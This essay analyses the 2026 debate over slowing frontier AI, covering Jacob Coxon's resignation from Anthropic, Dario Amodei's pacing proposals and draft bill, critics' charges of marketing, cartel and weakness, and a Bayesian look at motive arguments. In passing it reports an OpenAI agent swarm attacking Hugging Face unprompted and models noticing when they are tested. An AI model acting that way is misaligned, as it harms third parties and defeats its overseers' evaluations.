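The right-to-warn letter had 13 signatories, but more than 1,100 people signed *Pacing the Frontier* in July 2026, and the count later passed 1,300. The signatories, some of them senior, worked at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and smaller labs such as Thinking Machines and Safe Superintelligence. They asked the US government to support international coordination so that the world could control the pace of AI progress, especially once AI systems do much of the research themselves.

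In the 2024 letter, employees asked their employers to stop silencing them. In the 2026 letter, they asked a government to solve a problem that they thought no single employer could, because a lab that slowed down alone would fall behind.

Signing the 2026 letter took less courage. Amodei signed a statement that month that called for neither a stop nor a pause, so an Anthropic employee who asked for pacing was hardly defying him. The signatories came from rival companies, and a slowdown would threaten the growth that makes their shares valuable, though a critic could say that the labs would welcome an international arrangement that slowed Chinese competitors. The more than 1,100 names are still good evidence of what people inside the labs believe.

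### Coxon's resignation, hour by hour

Coxon is a 27-year-old British mathematician who joined OpenAI in 2023. He worked on pretraining, in which a model learns from huge amounts of text, images and code. He took note when safety staff, including Kokotajlo, left OpenAI, according to *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, a Wall Street Journal profile republished by Hindustan Times. In 2026 he moved to Anthropic, where he switched from pretraining to safety research a week before he resigned, according to The Free Press Journal's *Meet Jacob Coxon* (2026).

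People have explained what happened next as Anthropic marketing itself before its listing, outside advocates running a campaign, or Coxon acting on his own convictions. The table gives the main events in US Eastern time and the explanation each one supports. Some accounts date the thread to 9 September because it was already past midnight in London and Paris. The times for 8 September come mostly from the X account amuse, which takes Sacks's side.

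| When | What happened | Which explanation it favours |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 8 September, 7:46 pm | The Wall Street Journal's story goes online, by Sacks's account | None; anyone with a planned announcement might brief a newspaper |
| 8:04 pm | Coxon posts his thread | Conviction, since he accuses both his employers |
| By 8:19 pm | Calvin, Wildeford and Kokotajlo share it | Campaign |
| About 8:31 pm | An employee of Coefficient Giving shares it | Campaign, weakly |
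| 9:27 pm | Hubinger agrees with Coxon in public | Conviction, though some people saw marketing |
| 9 September | Coxon tells Fox News that he worked with no third parties | Conviction if true |
| By the evening of 9 September | The thread passes 115 million views | None |
| 12 September | All-In's hosts call it a doomer campaign; Amodei publishes his essay on pacing | Marketing, weakly, if Anthropic was using the attention |
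| Later | Pirate Wires reports that the communications firm DEY worked with Coxon | Campaign |
| 19 November | Coxon joins a protest outside Anthropic on the day of its listing | Conviction, and strongly against marketing |

Critics emphasised the thread's reach. Geudens (2026), in *What will actually cause AI to ‘kill all humans’*, embedded a copy of the first post that showed 167 million views and 162,000 reposts. X counts each time a post appears on a screen, so the number of people who saw it was far lower. Musk found the numbers suspicious for a nearly inactive account, but L'ADN noted that no independent inquiry had established an operation to manipulate opinion. An advocate's repost can help a post start spreading, but it can't by itself account for 162,000 reposts. Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* offers another explanation, which is that Americans were already souring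 on AI over jobs, electricity bills and data centres.

### How long he stayed and what he gave up

Mills (2026) published Coxon's own account in *Scoop* the day after he resigned. He had been at Anthropic for four months and left without any shares, because none vested until an employee had stayed for six. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he told Mills.

Townhall (2026) gave a different figure, less than two months, and relied on the writer Jordan Schachtel, who had dated a photograph of Coxon at a conference to 8 July. Schachtel had already issued a correction and then withdrew it. Four months is the better figure, because a photograph is poor evidence of when somebody changed jobs and four months is consistent with the vesting date that Coxon gave. If he had joined after 8 July, his shares would have been more than four months away from vesting. RedState,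 which is as hostile to him as Townhall, also accepts four months.

On either account he owned no Anthropic shares when he left. The Standard's *'Insane' to see AI in hands of private giants* (2026) says he resigned before his shares had "fully vested", which could mean he kept a few, but he told Mills that none had vested. The length of his stay matters more for judging what he could have learned. Someone with four months in a technical job knows little about what Anthropic's management intends, though his three years in pretraining taught him a lot about how fast the models were improving.

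His remark to Mills was only about Anthropic. He did keep shares in OpenAI, so he stood to gain if alarm about AI raises the value of AI companies. At Stanford on 9 November he called the shares "blood money" but said he had kept them because he liked money. People mocked him online, and within days he promised to donate the shares' full value to unnamed AI safety organisations. If he keeps the promise, he will have no stake left, but the organisations will gain when OpenAI does well, much as Moskovitz's charity gains from Anthropic.

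Coxon's sacrifice was therefore real but smaller than some of the coverage implied. He gave up shares he had not yet earned and kept those he had, whereas Kokotajlo risked shares he had already earned. Coxon could have waited two months, collected the shares and resigned after the listing, when his warning would have cost him nothing.

### Was it marketing by Anthropic?

The argument that the warnings were marketing rests on their timing and on Hubinger's post. Anthropic was weeks from its listing, and Axios reported that many people read the post as either a communications disaster or a calculated attempt to spread fear. HuffPost Greece's *Πάνω από 10% η πιθανότητα η ΑΙ να «σκοτώσει όλους τους ανθρώπους»* (2026) reproduced his words in English. He agreed with Coxon, put the risk of extinction above 10%, and wrote that Anthropic was trying its best but did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment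 for superintelligence". In a second post he said that the risk from present models was low and that he feared superintelligence arising from recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems.

Part of the warning could help Anthropic commercially, since customers hear that today's Claude is safe and investors hear that future versions may be extraordinarily powerful. But Anthropic sells itself as the careful lab, and its head of alignment research was admitting that nobody there knew how to make the company's main goal safe. L'ADN also points out that a company preparing a stock market listing has to be very careful about statements that might look like attempts to influence the market. The timing and the choice of speaker make it unlikely that the warning was a marketing move.

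The marketing explanation fits Coxon even less well. He wrote that neither company was acting responsibly, and in November, on the day Anthropic went public, he joined protesters outside its headquarters who wanted a ban on models that can build their successors on their own. "Anthropic should refuse to do RSI [recursive self-improvement]," he said. No company would hire someone to say that on such a day. His assurance in the thread that it was "not a marketing stunt" is not evidence, since a marketer would say the same.

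Anthropic could still have benefited from a resignation it didn't plan. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed, and his call for pacing soon followed. If critics mean that he made use of the attention, they may be right, but that claim about Amodei gives no reason to doubt Coxon.

### Was it a campaign by outside advocates?

This explanation has much better evidence, some of it from Coxon himself. He said that he decided to leave on his own and then sought advice from friends and members of the AI safety community, who quickly spread his statements. According to RedState, he admitted to the Washington Post that he had gathered about ten people in a group chat to help spread the post. That explains how three professional advocates noticed a nearly dormant account within 15 minutes.

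According to Asianet Newsable, Pirate Wires saw an email in which the firm DEY (in full, DEY. Ideas + Influence) tried to book an interview for Coxon, and spoke to two people familiar with the arrangement. DEY has also advised MIRI and Yudkowsky. RedState reports that the firm had booked interviews for MIRI's president, Nate Soares, in advance, to coincide with Coxon's publicity. If that is accurate, someone at DEY or MIRI knew about the publicity beforehand. Neither Coxon nor DEY answered Pirate Wires' requests for comment, and nobody has said who paid for the work, if anyone did.

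When Bret Baier of Fox News asked Coxon whether he had worked with any third parties on "this whistleblowing and coming out", he answered, "Not at all." He made a narrower claim to the Washington Post, that he had not worked with any organisation to promote the announcement before he posted it. RedState dates the DEY email to 9 September, the day after the thread, which would be consistent with the narrower claim. The answer to Baier was misleading even leaving DEY aside, because Coxon had already taken advice from people in the safety movement. He may have thought Baier was asking about his decision to resign, but viewers would not have understood the question that way.

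Hiring a publicist doesn't show that a person is insincere, because a frightened 27-year-old whose post had reached much of the internet overnight would want help with interviews, just as a fraud would. DEY also works for Gebru and for Stanford's medical school, so sharing a publicist is weak evidence of shared beliefs. Hiring one also has no bearing on whether AI is dangerous. The misleading answer is more damaging than the publicist, because parts of Coxon's story depend on his word.

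The grants are weaker evidence. The essay by amuse on X lists the Survival and Flourishing Fund's 2025 recommendations, which include $516,000 for Encode, more than $2 million for Kokotajlo's AI Futures Project, and $1.635 million for the AI Policy Institute, though Wildeford works for the AI Policy Network. Kokotajlo made similar arguments on Joe Rogan's podcast the same day. This shows that people who already agreed with Coxon had salaries and audiences when he needed them. Kokotajlo had also given up what he believed was a fortune before he had any such grant.

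The marketing and campaign explanations conflict. If Anthropic staged the resignation, the advocates were helping a company that MIRI wants to shut out of the race. If the advocates staged it, they were harming Anthropic weeks before the most important sale in its history. A Townhall article makes both accusations, listing Coxon's links to the safety movement to cast doubt on him and then calling fearmongering a "genius marketing tactic" for the AI companies.

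A critic who holds both views needs someone who benefits either way, and the X account amuse suggests Tallinn, as Sacks did. But the episode would make Tallinn's shares more valuable only if investors liked hearing that Anthropic was gambling with their lives, and there is little sign that they did.

### Goertzel's account and what answers it

Ben Goertzel published the most interesting critique on 15 September. The press had described a young programmer who looked up from his work one day, took fright and quit. Goertzel admits that he believed this at first, until his son looked into the details. He now calls Coxon a "long-time AGI doomer" who chose his moment with the help of his network. (That network is roughly what Gebru and Torres call TESCREAL.)

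The biography partly supports him. Coxon read Bostrom's *Superintelligence* at school and later joined a circle of rationalists in London. Townhall reports that in 2022 he received a $20,000 scholarship from a programme of Good Ventures, Moskovitz and Tuna's foundation. So his fears about AI came before the job, and journalists who described a sudden conversion were wrong.

Coxon doesn't appear to have replied to Goertzel by name, but several facts in the Journal's profile don't fit an infiltrator. A friend once tried to persuade him to leave pretraining because it could be dangerous for the world, but he stayed. He assumed governments would slow the race if they ever had to. Will DePue, a former colleague at OpenAI, called him a "normal researcher", and he was not a prominent member of San Francisco's safety scene. Coxon says AI progressed in mathematics much faster than he had expected.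 He seems to have worried in a general way for years, enjoyed the work and changed his mind about how much time was left.

Much of it is his own account, and friends tend to be kind. Goertzel also has an interest in the matter, since he has spent decades trying to build AGI and would like the public to be less afraid of it. But even if Goertzel is entirely right, his version contradicts the marketing explanation, because a person who feared AI before he had an employer in the industry did not learn the fear as a sales pitch.

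His critique does more to weaken a different claim, that Coxon's resignation is evidence of something alarming inside the labs. Outsiders learn much less when someone who already feared AI leaves a lab frightened than when someone who joined as a sceptic does, because the sceptic's change of mind suggests that they saw something there.

### What employees know that outsiders don't

Coxon rejects the word "whistleblower", which both his admirers and critics use, because he revealed no company secrets. When WIRED asked whether Anthropic was cutting corners, he said, "No, not yet." He told Mills that he had not seen the company compromise safety to beat competitors, but that pressure to race would eventually force it to. This is hard to reconcile with his public claim that neither company was acting responsibly, unless he thinks joining the race is itself irresponsible, which he probably does.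 His main complaint is a forecast that an outsider can also make.

Prospect's *We're all going to die, but not from AI* objects that journalists believed Coxon and Hubinger simply because they build the technology. This is a good objection to treating their percentages as measurements. Training models doesn't teach anyone how to estimate the odds of extinction, and Hubinger's industry colleagues disagree about them. Marcus Williams, who monitors AI agents at OpenAI, put the risk at 70% without stronger regulation or a coordinated slowdown. Prospect also complains, as Gebru and Torres do, that boosters and doomers both proclaim the technology's power. But evaluators outside the labs can test some of what employees claim, such as Coxon's statement that models now notice when someone is testing them.

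Coxon wrote that many executives and senior researchers choose their words to sound sensible in the press but express fear in private, which only an insider could know. If so, the hype charge is backwards, because people exaggerating for profit would sound more alarmed in public than in private. His misleading answer on Fox News is a reason for caution, since readers have to take his word for what colleagues told him.

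Hubinger's post is useful evidence because he wrote "we really do earnestly believe" it while still employed at Anthropic, where colleagues could contradict him. He had previously worked at MIRI, so he isn't a neutral witness either. The day after the thread, Paul Christiano joined OpenAI's board and its safety committee, and according to Axios he said building superintelligence without better alignment would probably mean permanently losing control of it. He had been saying similar things for years.

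## When lab leaders themselves ask for a slowdown

Critics can most easily treat an AI executive and a protester as one camp when both ask for AI to slow down. Dario Amodei asked for a slowdown on 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026) observed that Amodei repeated Coxon's diagnosis point by point without naming him, and that the two differed only about the solution. Amodei has since described his proposals in enough detail to show what Anthropic and its competitors would each have to give up.

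### The September essay

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gave two reasons for slowing down. The first was that AI had been improving much faster since about the summer, mainly because AI systems were helping to build their successors. The second was that in July a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked the AI platform Hugging Face without being told to. He thought a more capable swarm that behaved the same way could cause a catastrophe, and he admitted that Anthropic had had similar but less serious incidents.

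He defined pacing narrowly. It "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", he wrote, only that companies take enough time to make their models safe and let outsiders confirm it. He thought the 2023 proposal for a pause had made little sense because the models of that time were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous ones. He compared studying them to experimenting on bacteria to learn about human psychology. He argued that an extra year or two would be worthwhile now, because today's models show both how to build AI well and how it goes wrong. This is reasonable for safety research, but the 2023 letter also called for time to set up regulators and audits, and governments could have used that time however weak the models were.

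He proposed three steps:

1. **Embedded evaluators.** Each frontier lab gives a team of outside evaluators continuing access like an employee's. According to Infobae, they would have desks, badges and company computers, could talk to staff, and could publish without Anthropic's editorial control. Anthropic could remove sensitive information but could not cut a finding because it was unfavourable.
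2. **Coordination among democratic countries.** Labs agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress. In a passage that The American Conservative quotes, Amodei called regulation of every US frontier company the most effective method. Laws take time, however, so he wanted the labs to set standards voluntarily in the meantime, according to The Indian Express' *Anthropic co-founder’s 3 steps to pace AI development*. For that they would need a waiver from US antitrust law.
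3. **Global coordination.** Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, above all China, while checking that they comply.

Anthropic immediately committed to the first step, letting evaluators in. This allows outsiders to see what the company is doing but, as Infobae pointed out, doesn't slow anything down. The other two steps depended on competitors and governments.

The New Indian Express' *Who gets to set AI's speed?* describes the third step of Amodei's plan as four levels of agreement with China, rising from a ban on AI-assisted bioweapons to a full pause. The plan therefore includes the activists' main demand, a pause, but as the highest level of a negotiation that had not begun. One of the lower levels is a "speed limit" on recursive self-improvement, which Amodei compared to the SALT agreements that capped American and Soviet missiles.

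The same column explains a serious weakness in the comparison. Satellites can count missiles, but a data centre where an AI is training its successor looks the same from outside as one where it is answering users' questions. The 1963 test ban treaty left out underground tests because nobody could detect them from a distance. The column also applies a mathematical model of a race between two countries, from KU Leuven and the Future of Life Institute. In one of the model's four outcomes, the leader pauses while the country behind sprints to catch up. Amodei seems to expect this, and his answer is to control chip exports. In the model, however, the sprint ends when the country behind becomes more afraid of a catastrophe, and cutting its chip supply doesn't increase that fear.

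### How the other lab heads responded

Sam Altman wrote that he agreed "that we need to pace the frontier", and pledged that OpenAI would also let in independent evaluators. Elon Musk replied, "Dario is right." Outlook India's *Why AI’s Frontier Leaders Are Warning About The Race They Started* noted that neither man had endorsed the whole plan. According to Alberto's *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Demis Hassabis also expressed support. Mark Zuckerberg argued against a broad slowdown.

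Commercial interest explains some of these responses. Alberto thought that Anthropic and OpenAI were so far ahead that the others would struggle to catch up. If he is right, a limit on progress would help Altman keep his place near the front and hurt Zuckerberg, who is behind. Commercial interest explains Musk's and Hassabis's responses less well, since their labs would also have been behind. But Musk's three words committed xAI to nothing, and anyone who doubts that the plan will happen risks little by agreeing in general terms.

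Neither the US nor the Chinese government, the two that mattered most, wanted a slowdown. President Trump called fear of AI a "hoax" and asked when an industry's leaders had ever sought regulation that would bankrupt them. China's state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

### The bill Anthropic took to Congress

On 16 October, a month after the essay, Politico published a leaked draft of a federal AI safety bill that Anthropic had been showing to lawmakers. The draft was a second indication of what the company wanted. It let the Commerce Department ask a federal judge to halt a model only if the model foreseeably and imminently threatened to cause over $1 billion in damage or to kill or badly hurt more than 50 people. The risk also had to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. No other federal agency could suspend a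 model, according to CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers*.

That is a high bar. In *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), the law firm Baker Botts observed that none of the incidents the labs had recently disclosed had caused damage or deaths on that scale. So the government probably could not have used the power after the Hugging Face attack, which was half of Amodei's case for slowing down.

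Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic’s weak AI bill undermines its ‘safety first’ approach*, listed further problems with the draft. Evaluators would not need a licence, so labs could hire the least demanding ones. The judge would have to weigh the harm a halt would cause the developer and its users, but the draft did not mention the harm of failing to halt a dangerous model. The draft would also override state laws such as California's SB 53. Nathan Calvin of Encode, which had worked alongside Anthropic on SB 53, said the draft made him "viscerally angry". Hashim credited it with good provisions on security and on models that break out of containment.

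This draft is clearly self-interested, but not in the way the capture charge describes. The bill would have made it hard for the government to stop any frontier lab, which would have protected Anthropic's competitors too. Anthropic had a particular reason to want that protection, because in June the US government had forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks.

Anthony Cimino, who runs Anthropic's federal affairs team, answered the critics in a statement reprinted in thezvi's *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*. He said the draft put the company's June policy proposals into legal language, and that Amodei's ideas on pacing were too new to include. He promised to narrow the parts that override state law. He noted that the draft would let a court stop a lab from using a dangerous model internally, as well as from releasing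 it, and thezvi, who disliked almost everything else, agreed this was a big improvement.

### The November essay

Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, rejected a pause more firmly than he had in September, calling stopping or pausing AI "both infeasible and undesirable". He gave as reasons that authoritarian states might get there first, that the benefits are great, and that he believes people can build AI safely. He added that Anthropic would stop building AI if it ever stopped believing that.

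He then set out five principles for a federal law, which Hot Air summarised:

- Labs must assess the risks of a new frontier model before they train it or use it internally, as well as before release.
- Government agencies, or organisations they license, must test the models, and the government may block those with unacceptable risks.
- Every frontier company must admit embedded evaluators, who may work for the government or for a licensed private body.
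- Companies must wait, "perhaps 60 to 90 days initially", before they use a significantly more capable model to improve later ones. An agency could lengthen the wait, and safety work would probably be exempt.
- An agency sets safety and security requirements for each level of capability, and blocks the training or release of models that don't meet them.

Amodei compared the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor, because it would slow the loop in which each model helps build the next one faster. He suggested that the AI safety body at the National Institute of Standards and Technology serve as the agency. He preferred blocking to a cap on computing power.

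Dario also takes two positions that go against his own company's interest. He argues that states should be free to go further than the federal law in most areas, which conflicts with the October draft, and that companies that obey the law should still be liable if they carelessly cause harm. thezvi quoted both passages and strongly agreed with them in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*.

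Anthropic also took some steps alone. It delayed pretraining its next model from November to January, and held back general release of new frontier models until it could detect misuse better. It also decided to wait 14 days after training a frontier-advancing model before using it to develop later ones, except in safety work. These steps slowed the company a little, which it had not offered to do in September.

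*Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical Tech Trenches blog post, questions whether anyone outside Anthropic could know that the delay happened, because nobody else saw the original date and Anthropic alone decides when its preparations are good enough to begin. The post also gives the best reason to believe in the delay. Anthropic had already told investors in its October prospectus that it was putting off the training run by more than a month to protect the model from theft, and a false statement there would have carried legal risk. The prospectus described the delay as a business risk, and five weeks later it was being presented as an example of responsible leadership, though both descriptions can be accurate. Meanwhile, Anthropic kept releasing models that were ready to sell, including two on 9 November, ten days before the listing.

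### The charge that the plan is a cartel

Brivael Le Pogam, who co-founded an AI video start-up, said that rules aimed at labs with large legal teams would let those labs write the rules and "close the club" behind them, according to Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026). The American Conservative called the plan an AI cartel. The word fits one part of the plan quite well, because antitrust law normally forbids competitors from agreeing on how fast to improve their products, which is why Amodei asked for a waiver. If the labs ran such an agreement themselves, their customers would have good reason to object. In November he gave the main decisions to a government agency, which greatly weakened this part of the charge.

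The rest depends on whom the rules would cover. On 17 October Sacks objected that Anthropic's draft bill counted any model trained with more than 10²⁵ computing operations as a frontier model, and said that this would "eventually sweep in most of Silicon Valley". 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026) reprinted part of his post. According to Hot Air's article, today's leading models take about 10²⁷ operations, and the laws in California and New York start at 10²⁶. So the threshold is low, since a model trained with 1% of the leaders' computing power is hardly at the frontier.

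But under the framework that Anthropic (2026) published in June, the rules would cover a developer only if it passes the computing threshold and also either earns more than $500 million a year from AI or spends more than $1 billion a year on AI research and development. Anthropic's *Policy on the AI Exponential* repeats both conditions. Baker Botts described the draft bill as an expression of Anthropic's framework. The table shows how the bill would treat different companies if it keeps the financial test.

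| Developer | Over 10²⁵ operations? | Over $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending? | Covered? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Leading lab, such as Anthropic or OpenAI | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Start-up with a large model and $50 million in revenue | Yes | No | No |
| Start-up that builds products on another company's model | No | Perhaps, if it grows quickly | No |
| New lab with no sales that spends $1.5 billion a year on research | Yes | Yes | Yes |

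Sacks's claim about most of Silicon Valley is wrong under these terms. As computing gets cheaper, many more companies will eventually pass 10²⁵, but the bill would cover only those that also met the financial test. The new lab in the last row better supports the cartel charge. It has investors but no customers, might overtake Anthropic in a few years, and would have to meet the same requirements without any revenue to pay for them. If the bill drops the financial test, Sacks is largely right.

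The waiting period would probably hurt the leader most. Amodei says that the top American labs are rarely more than a few months apart, and he called Anthropic's six-week delay "very substantial" in such a race. A wait of 60 to 90 days could therefore use up much of a leader's advantage. The effect on other labs depends on wording that has yet to be written. If the wait applied only to models that advance the frontier, a lab that had only caught up could use its model immediately. Anthropic gains if a rival is about to pull ahead, and the essay came out in a month when Google was releasing strong new models. Hot Air quotes one person who accused Amodei of asking lawmakers to "pull the handbrake on everyone else".

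The American plan can't do much about China. Hot Air notes that it would bind only American labs, and that Chinese models anyone can download cost as little as one-thirtieth as much to run. Slowing its own members while the cheapest competitor carries on would be a poor way for a cartel to make money. The limits on chip exports that Amodei also wants would protect Anthropic's sales far more than the waiting period would.

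The fifth principle supports the critics better than anything else in the plan. A law that requires a company to satisfy an agency before training or releasing a powerful model is close to licensing, and large companies cope with licensing more easily than small ones. Until November, Anthropic had mostly backed disclosure rules, so the charge of regulatory capture fit poorly. It fits Amodei's latest proposal better. But a company that wanted protection would be unlikely to ask to remain exposed to lawsuits and to legislation in fifty states.

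### The charge that the plan is too weak

On 17 September, five days after Amodei's first essay, Stop the AI Race marched on OpenAI and Anthropic. The protesters want a full pause rather than the pacing he had called for, and they demanded that his staff resign, which suggests that they were not working for him.

That month, Senator Bernie Sanders of Vermont and Representative Greg Casar of Texas introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. Its two main provisions would permanently ban AI that surpasses human intellectual abilities and pause the development of advanced AI until comprehensive federal regulation is in place, according to Common Dreams' *As Anthropic CEO Calls for AI Slowdown, Experts and Lawmakers Warn* (2026). Sanders said that a driver racing towards a cliff hits the brakes rather than easing up on the gas. When Amodei's second essay appeared, Casar replied, "Blog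 posts are nice. Laws are better."

The bill's pause would last until Congress agreed on comprehensive rules, and Congress has never passed a federal AI law, so "temporarily" could mean many years. An American law also can't stop a Chinese lab, which is Amodei's first objection to any pause. Sanders and Casar may gain votes from attacking unpopular companies, but their bill would stop Anthropic's main work, so it is implausible that they wrote it to serve Anthropic.

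Some safety researchers criticised the details of Amodei's plan. Andrew Yoon of the nonprofit CivAI said that its waiting periods were too short and that nothing in it would stop progress "from dramatically accelerating from where it is today". Alek Westover and Nathan Sheffield of the AI Futures Project, which Daniel Kokotajlo runs, doubted that regulators could judge models one by one, because nobody knows how to measure reliably what a model might do later. They warned of "safety-washing or regulatory capture", in which companies carry on dangerously with official approval, so independent advocates have now also made the capture charge against Amodei.

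Company executives and independent safety advocates both use the word "pacing", which adds to the confusion. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as controlling when AI above a specified level of ability comes into existence in a country or worldwide. A long halt could count as pacing under that definition, but not under Amodei's September one.

Charlie Bullock of LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, judged Anthropic mainly by what it had lobbied for. In October he had called its draft bill "pretty reasonable" and more than other frontier labs had done, though weaker than the FRONTIER Act, a rival House bill. By 30 November he was much harsher. He liked Amodei's essay, but said the only federal bill Anthropic had supported contained none of the essay's good ideas, and predicted that the company would go on opposing strong laws. As a test, he proposed that somebody write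 the bill the essay describes and that Anthropic say publicly whether it supports it.

The blogger thezvi wrote that Amodei should say more clearly whether he would support a pause that included every country. Such a pause would remove only one of Amodei's three objections, the one about authoritarian states. His beliefs that AI will bring benefits and can be made safe would still count against it. Pause activists assume he wouldn't support it, and judging by his November essay, they are probably right. They disagree with him about whether a pause is desirable, as well as how to arrange one.

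### Karpf on sincerity and trust

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, published on the day of the march, Dave Karpf (2026) argued that Amodei may well be sincere but still should not set the rules. Karpf, who has studied technology executives' manifestos for years, wrote that he believes Amodei has a conscience and means what he says, and that he can't say the same of Altman or Musk. But he wrote that Amodei was "not worried enough to delay going public". He thought every proposal in the September essay benefited Anthropic, and that Amodei would revise any that got in the company's way.

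Karpf's main example is the embedded evaluators, whom Amodei had compared to the supervisors who work inside banks. Karpf replied that bank supervisors are there because the government requires it and can impose heavy fines. He also asked who would pay the evaluators, since Anthropic advertises entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year. He argued that an evaluator with the same skills who earned a fifth of that would eventually apply for a job at Anthropic, and one who earned the full salary would have to get it from people who have invested in the company. He expected the evaluators to end up like Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's books before the energy company collapsed.

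Amodei's November essay answers part of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators in every frontier company, and says they could come directly from the government. The October draft, however, is good evidence for Karpf's prediction. Five weeks after Amodei promised independent scrutiny, his company was circulating a bill under which evaluators needed no licence and were paid by the labs. Even the voluntary arrangement has fallen short, according to thezvi, because the labs are letting evaluators in but not giving them full employee access, to protect their intellectual property.

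Karpf is less convincing when he says that everything Amodei proposes gives Anthropic an advantage, since OpenAI matched the evaluators within days. But the rest of his argument doesn't depend on this. It requires only that an executive's interests will influence the rules he writes, whether he notices or not, so somebody else should write them. The argument doesn't apply to activists, who don't run the companies that the rules would govern.

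### The three demands compared

"Slowdown" covers demands with very different consequences for Anthropic. The company would keep training models, with delays, under Amodei's plan, but would have to stop under the Sanders and Casar bill or the treaty PauseAI wants. The table lists the terms, using Amodei's November proposals for American law as his plan.

| | Amodei's plan | Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | Pause treaty |
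| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| What stops | Using a much more capable new model to improve later ones; training or releasing a model that fails the agency's requirements | Superintelligent AI; for now, development of advanced AI generally | Training of the most powerful general AI systems |
| For how long | Perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which the agency could extend; a blocked model waits until it meets the requirements | The ban is permanent; the pause lasts until comprehensive federal rules are in place | Until people know how to build such systems safely and keep them under democratic control |
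| Who decides | A US government agency | Congress | The governments that sign |
| Who is bound | American frontier companies; smaller developers would be exempt | Developers under US law | Developers in every country that signs |

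## What changes when each group is judged by its own incentives

Amodei, Sanders and PauseAI disagree about how far AI should slow down, but all three base their demands on the claim that advanced AI is dangerous. Asking what a speaker gains if people believe that claim is useful only if the critic considers that speaker's own gain and is clear about what a motive can prove.

### What a motive can show

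Yudkowsky and Soares's objection to motive arguments is an old one in logic, where accepting or rejecting a claim because of where it came from is called the "genetic fallacy." Lander University's online textbook *Introduction to Logic* gives an example from American politics, in which Democrats claimed that a protective tariff would raise the cost of living. An opponent answered by recalling a past Democratic failure, when costs had been higher than ever. Even if he was right, he had not shown that the tariff would not raise the cost of living. A critic who says that AI must be safe because Altman profits from talk of danger makes the same mistake.

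The textbook also notes that a witness's character is relevant to weighing their testimony. When someone argues that AI systems will pursue goals nobody intended, a listener can examine the reasons regardless of who gives them. But when Hubinger puts the risk of extinction above 10%, or Coxon reports what executives say in private, much of the claim's credibility depends on the speaker, so his interests matter.

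In *Argument Content and Argument Source*, the psychologists Hahn, Harris and Corner point out that traditional ways of judging arguments ignore how reliable the source is. They prefer a Bayesian approach, which treats an argument as evidence that should raise or lower a person's degree of belief. The strength of a warning then depends on its likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the speaker is to give it if the danger is real than if it isn't. If the speaker is equally likely to give the warning either way, the ratio is 1 and the listener learns nothing about the danger.

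People seem to reason roughly like this already. In *Because Hitler did it!*, Harris, Hsu and Madsen (2012) studied arguments that reject an idea because Hitler favoured it. On a Bayesian view, such an argument has some force if Hitler favoured bad ideas much more often than good ones. Participants estimated the relevant probabilities in two experiments and were given the frequencies in a third. Their ratings of how convincing the argument was matched the Bayesian calculations well. *Discounting testimony with the argument ad hominem* tested a rival theory, in which the strength of a personal attack depends on whether it breaks the rules of fair discussion. That theory could not explain the results, because participants were extremely sensitive to whether the attack was relevant to the truth of the claim.

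So asking about a speaker's motives is not irrational. But the participants in those experiments knew the relevant frequencies or could estimate them, whereas nobody has counted how often AI executives give false alarms. A listener can also be good at discounting biased speakers but wrong about who a speaker works for.

### A worked example

These numbers are illustrative, since nobody has measured the real ones. Suppose a listener thinks there is a 10% chance that advanced AI poses a serious danger, and then hears a lab executive warn about it. She thinks he would give this warning with probability 0.6 if the danger were real, and 0.5 if it weren't, because it might still bring him investors or favourable rules. The likelihood ratio is 0.6 divided by 0.5, or 1.2.

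She could have heard the warning in two ways. The chance that the danger is real and he warns is 0.1 × 0.6, or 0.06. The chance that it isn't real and he warns anyway is 0.9 × 0.5, or 0.45. The first is about 12% of their sum, so her belief that the danger is real rises only from 10% to about 12%.

Next she hears a warning from an outsider with no stake in a lab. The outsider would warn with probability 0.3 if the danger were real and 0.1 if it weren't, a ratio of 3. The same calculation gives 0.03 and 0.09, so the outsider's warning alone would raise her belief from 10% to 25%. The outsider is less likely than the executive to warn in either case, but the outsider's warning is stronger evidence because the outsider would rarely warn if the danger weren't real.

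If the executive and the outsider reached their views independently, their ratios multiply to 3.6, and hearing both raises the listener's belief to about 29%. A listener who treats them as one camp gives the outsider the executive's ratio of 1.2 as well, so the ratios multiply to 1.44 and her belief rises to about 14%.

| What the listener hears | Probability if the danger is real | Probability if it isn't | Ratio | Belief, starting from 10% |
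| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Executive warns | 0.6 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 12% |
| Outsider warns | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| Both warn independently | 0.18 | 0.05 | 3.6 | 29% |
| Both warnings, with the outsider mistaken for an executive | 0.36 | 0.25 | 1.44 | 14% |
| Both only repeat the same forecast | 0.3 | 0.1 | 3 | 25% |
| Committed advocate warns | 0.95 | 0.9 | 1.06 | 10.5% |

An argument about motive can at most reduce a warning's likelihood ratio to 1. If the executive would give the warning just as readily without any danger, the listener returns to her starting estimate of 10% and has no reason to go lower. Critics who move from "Amodei profits from this" to "there is nothing to fear" treat an uninformative warning as evidence of safety.

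Executives may also deserve a higher ratio than the example gives them, because they see unreleased models. António Guterres, the UN secretary-general, said in September that the world could not ignore these concerns, especially from people on the front line of AI development, according to Interia's *Rośnie strach przed sztuczną inteligencją. Zostały nam cztery lata?*. A fair estimate includes both this knowledge and the financial interest Sacks pointed to.

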